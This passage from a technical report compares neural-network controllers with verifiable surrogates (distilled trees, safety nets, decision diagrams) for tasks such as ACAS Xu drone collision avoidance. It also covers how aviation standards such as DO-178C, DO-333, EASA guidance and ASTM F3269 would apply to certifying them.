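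In the third experiment, a car had to leave a parking space tighter than any in training. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions, and none of 15 networks did. But the average success rates were almost the same, at 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks, and both are too low for a product.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that require an algorithm with organised memory. They designed mazes with few walls, where a simple rule such as following the right-hand wall doesn't work. A program search guided by a language model found breadth-first search, a standard method that explores squares in order of distance. This method solved both the smaller and larger mazes, while the networks averaged about 0.1 out of 1 even on the smaller ones. However, breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares,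 which a physical robot can't do.

Distilled trees don't reliably generalise better either. When Laflamme and colleagues tested their gear-shifting controllers on other driving cycles, three-level trees did worse and varied more than the networks, while six-level trees did about as well. An engineer can't assume that a surrogate will make up for lost performance by handling new conditions better. Driving more slowly and using fewer inputs seem to help in many cases, but a network can do both too.

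### Measuring the loss for a certification decision

A manufacturer choosing between options A and B should compare the surrogate with the shielded network, because the unshielded network isn't one of the choices. The comparison should also include the controller the product would replace, as Laflamme and colleagues did, because a surrogate that performs 12% worse than the network may still be an improvement for the customer.

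The comparison should run in closed loop and use the units that matter for the product, such as fuel, travel time or hours without a blackout. Training reward is a proxy for these measures and may omit some of them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) separately reports how often the tree balances for all 1,000 steps, its average reward over 50 runs, and how closely its actions match the network's. Only the first two measure performance. The tree chooses from fixed torque levels while the network's torque varies continuously, so their actions will differ somewhat even if the tree does the job perfectly.

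Measuring a small performance difference reliably takes many runs. On Ringer and Tokic's pendulum task, the tree averaged −207 and the network −174, with standard deviations of about 212 and 107 across runs. With 100 independent runs of each, the standard error of the difference would be about 24, so a gap of 33 could easily be due to chance. Starting both controllers from the same states usually reduces this noise, because a hard start then affects both.

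Engineers also need a figure for the worst runs alongside the averages, such as the longest settling time or the highest load on any line. A surrogate has an advantage here because they can use a solver to look for bad cases as well as testing at random. For example, Bastani and colleagues proved that the ball in toy Pong always returns within 40 steps. If the tree and the environment model are simple enough, an engineer could similarly try to prove that a machine always settles within a given time, whereas simulating a network can give only the worst time observed so far.

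Lost performance matters most when it is dangerous. Poorer fuel economy costs money but doesn't cause an accident. A grid controller that keeps the power on for fewer days causes blackouts, which can endanger people. A car that takes three and a half times as long to settle on its path may stay within the permitted area but spend more time near the edge, where an unexpected push is more likely to move it outside.

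A safety proof covers only the unsafe states it lists, so it can miss harm caused by a slower controller. One of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks models blood sugar control in diabetic patients. Its safety property requires glucose to stay above a minimum, since very low blood sugar is an immediate danger. The program took about 5% longer than the shielded network to reach a steady state. If glucose started too high, this delay would keep it high for longer, which is also harmful but wouldn't violate the safety property. If such a delay matters medically, the engineers should add an upper limit or a deadline to the safety property and verify the program again.

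## What does aircraft collision avoidance show?

Collision avoidance for drones is a rare case in which researchers have built several alternative designs for the same function: neural networks alone, networks with a guard around them, and an exact replacement that contains no network. The function is part of ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that large airliners carry today.

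### Seven inputs, five advisories and a very large table

ACAS Xu protects one aircraft, the ownship, from another, the intruder. Once a second, it takes seven inputs:

- the distance between the two aircraft;
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation;
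- the previous advisory.

It then issues one of five horizontal advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. Weak left and right are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right are turns of 3 degrees per second. The aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The advisories come from lookup tables. Engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. They laid a grid over the possible states and calculated the expected cost of every advisory at every grid point. In flight, the system looks up the costs for the current state and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

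The first tables took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues). Engineers cut this to about 2 GB by removing grid points where the costs barely change, which left 120 million points with five costs each. That is still too much for ordinary avionics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed to run the tables at 4 GB or more, while recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB.

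Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the tables. This reverses the usual order of distillation, because the network is a compressed copy of the reference table. The manufacturer still has the same choice of shipping a network, a network with a guard, or something simpler that engineers can check completely.

The reversal does make checking easier. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that a network's expected behaviour is generally specified only by a set of examples, which is incomplete. The ACAS Xu table gives the expected advisory at every grid point, so engineers can compare any copy with all of them. An engineer who starts from a network can create a similar reference by rounding its inputs to a grid and recording its output at every point, if the grid is small enough.

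### Networks without a guard

The best-known replacement is a set of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and outputs a score for each advisory, where lower is better. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

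*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. It separates states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from states where the advisory is a turn.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where no turn is needed | Agreement where a turn is needed |
|---|---|---|
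| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

An overall average would hide this weakness. If nine in ten states needed no turn, for example, the network in the first row would still agree with the table 94% of the time. Boniol and colleagues explain that the clear-of-conflict states form large, uniform regions that are easy to learn, while those that need a turn occupy narrow regions with complicated boundaries.

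These figures count a weak left in place of a strong left as a disagreement, just like a left in place of a right, though the first mistake is probably less serious. The networks may have learned from an older version of the tables. Boniol and colleagues' five tables contain about 449 million states and ten values of the time to loss of vertical separation, whereas the early tables had 120 million points and the networks cover nine values. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from changes to the tables rather than from the networks copying them poorly.

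Disagreement with the table also isn't the same as a collision. To find out whether the networks avoid collisions in closed loop, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so that the networks had a finite number of possible inputs.
2. They divided all the collision states into about 1.27 million cells.
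3. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see in which of those places they would have issued the advisory that led to the cell.
4. They repeated this until no earlier state was left, which cleared the cell, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.
5. If they reached the beginning of an encounter, they replayed it with the original networks, without rounding.

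The search usually found a real collision within a minute, even with perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. In one case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path. The networks then issued an advisory to turn back into the path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

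Another collision followed a sudden switch from weak left to strong right as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. Both numbers mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

Random testing would have struggled to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number developers had used to evaluate the original system. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so most batches contained none.

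Bak and Tran also proved that the networks are safe in part of the range, where the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, as long as the rounding step stays in place. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on this proof would have to ship the rounding step too.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results don't show that the reference table would have avoided the collisions. In one case, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way. A perfect copy of the table might fail there too. The jump at 180° looks more like a problem with the networks.

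### Networks with a safety net

A safety net stores the correct advisory for every state where the network gets it wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for ACAS Xu. In the version by Christensen and colleagues, construction takes three steps:

1. Train the network on every grid point in the table.
2. Run it on every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
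3. Store each point where they differ, together with the table's advisory.

In flight, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the store. If the point is there, the software uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combination therefore matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, although a worse network requires a larger store.

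A safety net resembles a shield in that a check determines whether the network's output is used, but it has no model of the environment and guarantees only agreement with the table. If an entry in the table leads to a collision, the safety net reproduces that entry.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is normally a mistake but makes sense here because each network only has to memorise a known table and never receives a new input. Sizes are in MiB, which are about 5% larger than megabytes.

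| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in the memory of current avionics, and a lookup takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. For VCAS, the networks get only about one point in 45 wrong, but the store takes up over 99% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues used a format that needs about 280 bytes per stored point, and they estimate that a more compact one would cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

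Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS Xu tables, but a table for the simplified systems would be much smaller. Their safety nets return only an advisory, not its cost. Because the grid is regular, a plain list could store the same advisories in order, using one byte per grid point. The list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. Packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the VCAS list to about 17 MiB, slightly below even the estimate for the compact format. Keeping the networks therefore offers no clear memory saving for these two systems.

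The result could differ for the full system, ACAS Xu. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. They warn that the sizes they report don't predict the size of a production system.

### Grid points and the space between them

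A real aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. In HCAS, the angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a 4.5-degree change shifts the intruder's rounded position sideways by almost 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

In Christensen and colleagues' design, the deployed software rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that they have checked. They haven't checked whether the advisory at that grid point is the right one for the aircraft's actual position. They note that the original software for these tables interpolates the costs from the surrounding grid points, so it can choose a different advisory between points.

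Damour and colleagues checked continuous regions instead. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divides the space into boxes with grid points at the corners. A verifier works out which advisories the network could issue anywhere in a box and checks that they are consistent with the table's. If the verifier can't confirm this, the box goes into the safety net. A fast, approximate verifier decided most boxes, and slower, exact ones checked the rest.

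This gives a stronger guarantee, because the network can receive the unrounded state. It also takes more computation. Damour and colleagues kept both speeds constant and the aircraft at the same altitude, which left 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. Adding the two speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation would multiply that number many times over. Checking grid points only requires running the network, so it works for any type of network, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of points.

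Because rounding can differ between processors and software libraries, engineers would need to repeat the check on grid points on the flight computer.

### An exact decision diagram without a network

Boniol and colleagues removed the network altogether and converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a compact way of storing a long series of yes-or-no tests.

Suppose a system should give an alert if an intruder is close and is also either fast or heading towards the ownship. A full decision tree tests all three conditions on every path, which takes seven tests in total: one at the top, two below it and four below those. But an intruder that isn't close never triggers an alert, one that is close and fast always does, and heading matters only if the intruder is close and slow. A decision diagram leaves out tests that can't change the answer and stores identical parts only once, so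 it needs only three tests.

The number of tests a diagram needs depends on their order. If the diagram tests speed first, then distance, then heading, it needs four tests. It has to test whether the intruder is close on both branches, and those two tests can't be merged because only one of them leads to the heading test. For large tables, changing the order can change the total by hundreds of thousands of tests.

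To build the diagrams for ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of the six inputs other than the previous advisory and encoded the numbers in a total of 30 bits. They used Gray code, a form of binary in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4, for example, changes all three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so giving them similar codes makes it easier to merge parts of the diagram.

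They then collected all the states for each advisory and confirmed that every state has exactly one advisory, so they could leave out the one with the largest diagram, since it applies whenever none of the other four does. A program that tries different bit orders reduced one of the diagrams from 902,180 tests to 483,638.

The table compares the memory needed for each previous advisory. The safety net figure is an earlier estimate that Boniol and colleagues cite for a case with one input fixed.

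| Design | Memory per previous advisory |
|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB |
| Networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB |

The five diagrams take about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the costs. A list of only the advisories would need about 90 MB per table at one byte per advisory, or about 34 MB at three bits. The diagrams are at least 12 times smaller than such lists, so most of the compression is real, unlike in the safety nets for HCAS and VCAS.

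The diagrams are also fast. Boniol and colleagues timed the diagram for a previous advisory of strong right on 10 million random states, using a desktop computer and several small boards. The times are in microseconds.

| Computer | Network, average | Network, slowest | Diagram, average | Diagram, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.5 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
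| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |

ACAS Xu has one second for each decision, and even the slowest network took less than a fiftieth of that. Speed is therefore not a reason to choose the diagram, although the time it saves could be useful on a shared processor. For a safety-critical system, the slowest times matter more than the averages, and the test may not have produced the slowest possible times. Boniol and colleagues got much steadier times by running the diagram on a programmable chip. Every decision took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds, but the diagram used over 70% of the chip's built-in memory.

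The drawback is the program's size. A generator converts the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C, plus a few hundred lines that do the evaluation. No engineer could review that much code by reading it, so this surrogate lacks the readability of a small decision tree.

The assurance comes instead from an exhaustive check. Boniol and colleagues ran the generated code on every entry in the tables and got the correct advisory each time. This check would catch a mistake in the diagram or the code generator, so neither has to be trusted. It could also cover the compiler if engineers repeated it with the final machine code on the flight computer. Running all 449 million states would take about an hour at the average speed of the BeagleBone Green, the slowest board in the table.

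As with the safety net, the check covers grid points. The diagram also depends on rounding the state to the nearest point, and it can't interpolate because it contains no costs.

### Why the diagram can't handle several intruders

Dropping the costs causes a bigger problem when there is more than one intruder, because ACAS Xu combines the costs for all the intruders before it chooses an advisory. Suppose weak left, clear of conflict and weak right have costs of 1, 2 and 50 for intruder A, and 50, 2 and 1 for intruder B. The best advisory is weak left for A alone and weak right for B alone. For both together, the best advisory is clear of conflict, whether the system adds the two costs or takes the larger one for each advisory.

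The diagrams would return only "weak left" and "weak right", which doesn't show that flying straight is almost as good for each intruder. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their design works only for a single intruder. Storing the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. They suggest handling the large clear-of-conflict regions separately to make room, but haven't built this.

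The safety nets for HCAS and VCAS have the same limitation, because Christensen and colleagues trained those networks to pick the best advisory rather than to estimate costs. The original 45 networks do output costs, which can be used in decisions about several intruders, though nobody has shown that the costs are accurate enough for this. A manufacturer that replaced the original networks with the diagrams would therefore lose a function that the product needs in busy airspace. It could keep the full tables for those encounters, but it would then face the memory problem again.

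### Which specification is correct?

An exact copy reproduces any flaws in the original. Decision diagrams make it easy to test the original, because an engineer can write a property as a second diagram and have a program search for states that violate it. The program either produces an example of a violation or shows that the property holds at every grid point.

Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks. Five held in both studies wherever the researchers tested them. The table lists the other five. Each previous advisory has its own reference table, so a property can hold for some of these tables and fail for others.

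| Property | Networks | Reference tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of clear of conflict stays below a limit | held for 41 of 45, no result for 4 | failed for 3 of 5 |
| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | failed for 35 of 36 | failed for 3 of 5 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | held for the 1 tested | failed for 2 of 5 |
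| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | no result for the 1 tested | failed for 2 of 5 |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left, the next is weak left or clear of conflict | failed for the 1 tested | held |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables, and ask where the "ground truth" should lie. The comparison supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. Katz and colleagues tested property 5 only for a previous advisory of clear of conflict, and the reference table for that advisory also satisfies it. The property fails in the tables for weak right and strong right, but nobody had tested the networks for those advisories. Property 7 was never proved for any network, and property 2 had already failed for most of them.

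That leaves property 1 as the only possible contradiction. But properties 1 and 2 are about costs, which the diagrams don't contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested modified versions of both properties. The result for property 1 may therefore apply to a slightly different property from the original.

The disagreement about the specification remains, and it was already visible in 2017. When property 2 failed, Katz and colleagues gave up the property, because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advisory and they judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. When property 8 failed, they found that the network differed from the table, treated the table as correct, and planned to retrain the network.

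It is reasonable to treat the table as the specification because it is complete, it comes from an explicit calculation of expected costs, and a copy either matches it or doesn't. Christensen and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a safety net meets several of EASA's objectives for machine learning. But the calculation minimises the average cost over a model of how aircraft behave, which doesn't guarantee a good decision in every encounter. Bak and Tran make a similar point about the usual test for these systems, which compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that test and still cause some collisions, as the networks did when the intruder approached from behind.

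Properties written by experts express what people actually want, but ten of them cover only a small part of the possible encounters, and the experts can get them wrong. Each property also concerns a single advisory, so a system could satisfy all ten and still steer the aircraft into a collision over the next minute.

Engineers could partly settle the question by testing the tables in closed loop, as Bak and Tran did with the networks. Their method only needs to run the controller on a finite set of inputs, so it should also work with the decision diagrams. If the tables avoid the collisions that occurred with the networks, the compression caused those collisions, and an exact copy of the tables solves the problem. If the same collisions appear, engineers need to correct the tables before copying them.

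## What do aviation rules require of the software that is shipped?

The manufacturer of a collision avoidance system has to show an authority that the software in the aircraft meets its requirements, whether those come from a table or from a list of properties. For conventional software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Most of DO-178C works well for a small surrogate. Neural networks fit the standard poorly, so the authorities are preparing extra guidance for them, much of it still in draft.

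### From requirements to executable code

DO-178C consists of objectives for planning, developing and verifying software. The number that apply depends on the assurance level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | as for B, and each condition changes a decision on its own |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision goes both ways |
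| C | major | 62 | every statement runs |
| D | minor | 26 | none |
| E | no safety effect | 0 | none |

The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could lead to loss of control. The same surrogate could therefore have to meet 26 objectives on a small drone and 71 on an airliner.

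Engineers first assign some of the aircraft system's requirements to the software. Developers turn these into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They keep a record that links each piece of code to a low-level requirement, and each low-level requirement to a high-level one. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that no requirement was missed, or up to find out why a line of code exists. Level D omits most of the objectives for low-level requirements and source code.

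Some requirements don't follow from a higher-level one, such as a requirement a developer might set for how often to read a sensor. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. The developers must justify each one and report it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and should be removed. The tests run on the compiled program because that is what runs on the aircraft. At level A, engineers must also verify any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to a line of source code.

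In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why this scheme doesn't work for a neural network. All the neurons take part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. Nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement.

### What a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when a mathematical proof counts as verification. Engineers can use proofs in place of many reviews of the requirements, design and source code. A proof can also replace many tests of the compiled program if it covers the machine code or the engineers show that compilation preserves the property they proved.

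Structural coverage can't be measured without tests, so the engineers must instead show that they have proved each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. They must still run some tests on the target computer, since a proof about a program can't reveal a timing fault or a badly connected input.

DO-333 also requires that the proof method be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and that the engineers justify every assumption. A numerical solver that stops when the remaining error is small isn't sound in this sense unless someone checks its answer exactly.

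The closed-loop proofs for surrogates cover only part of what an applicant has to show. In DO-178C's terms, they are evidence that the software's requirements satisfy the system's requirements. The applicant also has to justify the assumptions behind the proofs, including the environment model, for instance by comparing the model with flight data. Separate evidence is needed that the compiled code computes the same function as the tree.

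### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers use many programs to build and check a surrogate, and a fault in any of these programs could leave an error in the surrogate. DO-178C requires engineers to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works. DO-330 describes how to do this at five levels of rigour, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

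For level A software, a code generator whose output goes into the aircraft unchecked needs TQL-1. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers also use its results to justify skipping other activities.

The program that distils the tree needs no qualification if engineers verify the finished tree and its code completely. This avoids a lot of work, because distillation usually relies on research software that would be very hard to qualify. But engineers do rely on the solver's answer, so they can either qualify the solver or choose one that writes out its proof step by step and qualify a much smaller program that checks the steps.

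### Applying the objectives to a distilled tree

Many of the objectives would be easy to meet if a drone used a decision tree the size of Bastani and colleagues' largest one for Pong, which has 384 comparisons and 385 leaves. Reviewers could compare the source code with the tree line by line. The longest path through the tree limits the running time, and the program needs no loops.

Structural coverage is also manageable. One test for each leaf, 385 in all, covers both outcomes of every comparison. Each comparison contains a single condition, so level A's stricter coverage rule requires no more tests than level B's. Testing the compiled program just below and just above each threshold adds 768 tests.

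If the manufacturer instead stores the tree as a table and writes a short program to read it, a few tests would cover the whole program while using only a fraction of the table, much as one test can cover a network. DO-178C calls such a table a parameter data item and requires engineers to verify its contents as well.

Traceability is the hardest part. Under DO-178C, every branch in the code should trace to a requirement, but the tree's thresholds came from training. If the engineers copied the whole tree into the low-level requirements, every test would pass, but the tests would show only that the code matches the tree, not that the tree is right. The FAA describes the same difficulty with neural networks, where the low-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself and designers can't derive them from the higher-level requirements.

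A closed-loop proof can supply part of the missing link. Take the one-variable system x′ = x + u again, which is unsafe when x is outside the interval from −1 to 1, and suppose that training produced this tree:

- if x ≤ −0.37, use u = +0.4;
- otherwise, if x ≤ 0.41, use u = 0;
- otherwise, use u = −0.4.

The high-level requirement is that every step from a state in the interval leads to another state in the interval. The last branch meets this requirement because it takes any x between 0.41 and 1 to a value between 0.01 and 0.6. The other two branches also meet it. Each branch therefore traces to a requirement, and the proof shows that the branch satisfies it.

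With the other threshold fixed, however, any value from −0.37 to 1 would be just as safe, so safety alone doesn't justify choosing 0.41. An engineer could record 0.41 as a derived requirement, together with the safe range and the test results that favour this value, or round it to 0.4 and repeat the proof and the tests. This becomes laborious with hundreds of thresholds, because the safe range for each one depends on the others. It is also uncertain whether an authority would accept such a justification for hundreds of numbers.

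Training can also leave unnecessary branches. If both sides of a comparison lead to the same action, engineers can remove the comparison without changing the tree's behaviour. A branch that the system never reaches in the model needs more thought, because it might help after an unexpected disturbance. If engineers keep it, it needs its own requirement, as does the "abort" branch in the program that Zhu and colleagues made for the Duffing oscillator.

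Tests with abnormal inputs raise a similar problem. If a sensor reading is invalid, every comparison with it is false, and the tree returns whichever leaf those results lead to. The developers must therefore decide what the software should do instead and write a requirement for it.

### Whether the network's role in design matters

Some of the authorities' statements suggest that a network's part in the design no longer matters once engineers have fully verified the result. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. The FAA holds companies responsible for their products "regardless of how those artifacts are created". DO-178C likewise doesn't require programmers to explain how they came up with an algorithm.

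But in the same paper, EASA says that the behaviour of a machine-learning model can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Strictly, the two statements don't conflict, because one is about tools and the other is about machine-learning systems. A distilled tree doesn't clearly fit either category, and which statement applies to it depends partly on whether it legally counts as machine learning.

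Training also matters for a technical reason. Verification checks software against its requirements, so it can miss problems the requirements don't cover. The training reward for Laflamme and colleagues' gear-shifting trees left out comfort. If the requirements had left it out too, the trees could have passed verification despite changing gear too often.

The training history therefore matters more when the requirements leave more of the controller's actions undetermined. If engineers check a copy of the ACAS Xu tables at every grid point, how they produced it doesn't matter at those points. But many different trees can satisfy a safety property, and training determines which one the manufacturer gets. The manufacturer can either write more requirements, for instance about comfort and settling time, or show that the training was adequate for the behaviour that the requirements don't cover.

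### What the authorities ask of a network

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. In the version in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Write requirements for the machine-learning component.
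2. Collect and manage the data.
3. Plan the learning process, and train the model.
4. Verify the trained model.
5. Implement the model in the form that will run in the product.
6. Verify that implementation and integrate it into the system.
7. Check the data and the learning independently, then check the component against its requirements.

The requirements must include an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the network must work as expected. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this domain also guides the selection, collection and preparation of the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA then expects the data to be complete, accurate and correctly labelled. EASA also expects the applicant to measure performance on independent data that reflects real operation, and to give a numerical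 bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs.

A proof about a tree doesn't need that last kind of bound, because it covers every state in a region, not just a sample. But it does need evidence that the environment model is accurate, which may require just as much data.

The W distinguishes the trained model from the inference model. The trained model is the network at the end of training, which is usually done on powerful laboratory computers. The inference model is the version that runs in the aircraft, perhaps with its numbers stored in fewer bits to save memory. EASA focuses on the inference model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the applicant must document every transformation between the two and demonstrate that none of them degrades the model's behaviour.

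One way to do this is to run both versions on the same inputs, compare their outputs and measure the inference model's performance again. This method has the same weakness as measuring a surrogate's fidelity. The draft industry standard for machine learning adds that engineers can't verify the match for pieces of software or hardware in isolation and have to assess it once the pieces are together.

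Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's focus on the development process and wants more evaluation of the deployed artifact. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements about six characteristics of a trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the operational design domain. Applicants must then show how the deployed system meets those requirements.

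One neural network has already gone through this process. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document specific to one project.

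### How a monitor can lower the level asked of the network

A flight controller could need level A, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components that include level A or B items. Option B may avoid this limit, because a monitor and fallback can prevent a fault in the network from causing an accident on its own.

ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows such arrangements. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both fail, the manufacturer may develop one of them to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. The manufacturer could therefore develop a network to level C if it develops the monitor and fallback to level A.

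It is difficult to show that the network and its fallback are independent, because independence applies to their requirements and development as well as their hardware. A fallback distilled from the network is hardly independent in origin, though its proof doesn't rely on the network being correct. If the engineers used the same environment model to train the network and to prove the fallback safe, an error in the model could affect both. They would need to check the model against separate data and explain why the remaining common faults are acceptable.

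ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269, describes this architecture in more detail. It calls the network a complex function and assumes that it does not meet normal aviation development standards. The assured components include the monitor, the switch between controllers, the fallbacks (which F3269 calls recovery functions) and an input manager that checks sensor data before the others use it.

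*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function need the same assurance level as the function that the network performs. If that function is level A, all four components must be level A too.

The recovery function may perform less well than the network, but it must work safely throughout the network's range of operation. At every point in that range, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and the recovery function must be able to deal with it. If a network flies a drone at up to 100 knots but the recovery function has been proven only up to 80, the manufacturer must extend the recovery function's proven range or limit the drone to 80 knots.

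ASTM also distinguishes the bounds of safe operation from the threshold at which the monitor hands over control. The threshold must leave enough time for the recovery. Crossing the bounds counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, whatever the network did.

The manufacturer can't install just any network behind the monitor. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised manufacturers to design, test and validate the complex function so that it performs as intended. It also said that repeated recoveries in one mission may indicate that the function doesn't. Zhu and colleagues' 18-variable oscillator would raise concerns by that measure, because the shield intervened about 94 times per run on average.

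It is unclear how much relief the authorities will give for this architecture. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives no relief simply because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system, and that the Collins network received none on those grounds. This doesn't rule out the argument from independence, which depends on what the other components can prevent. But the Collins network was already at level D, so the case didn't test whether a monitor can lower a high level.

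The FAA treats run-time assurance as a research topic and asks why a secondary system that can guarantee safe performance should be only a backup. This is in effect the argument for option A, and a manufacturer that prefers option B can usually answer only that the network performs better.

F3269 does support option B's advantage when the network needs updating. ASTM says the 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex function after the first certification, with minimal changes to the approval. But the FAA still expects each new version of a trained network to go through safety assurance.

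### The state of the rules in December 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aerospace Innovations, a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

EASA also publishes concept papers so that applicants know what to expect before binding rules exist. In the second issue, published in March 2024, EASA noted that high safety standards were leading some applicants to choose knowledge-based AI over machine learning. That issue covered only machine learning, and EASA's guidance at the time focused on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Most controllers in the surrogate literature, however, are trained with reinforcement learning.

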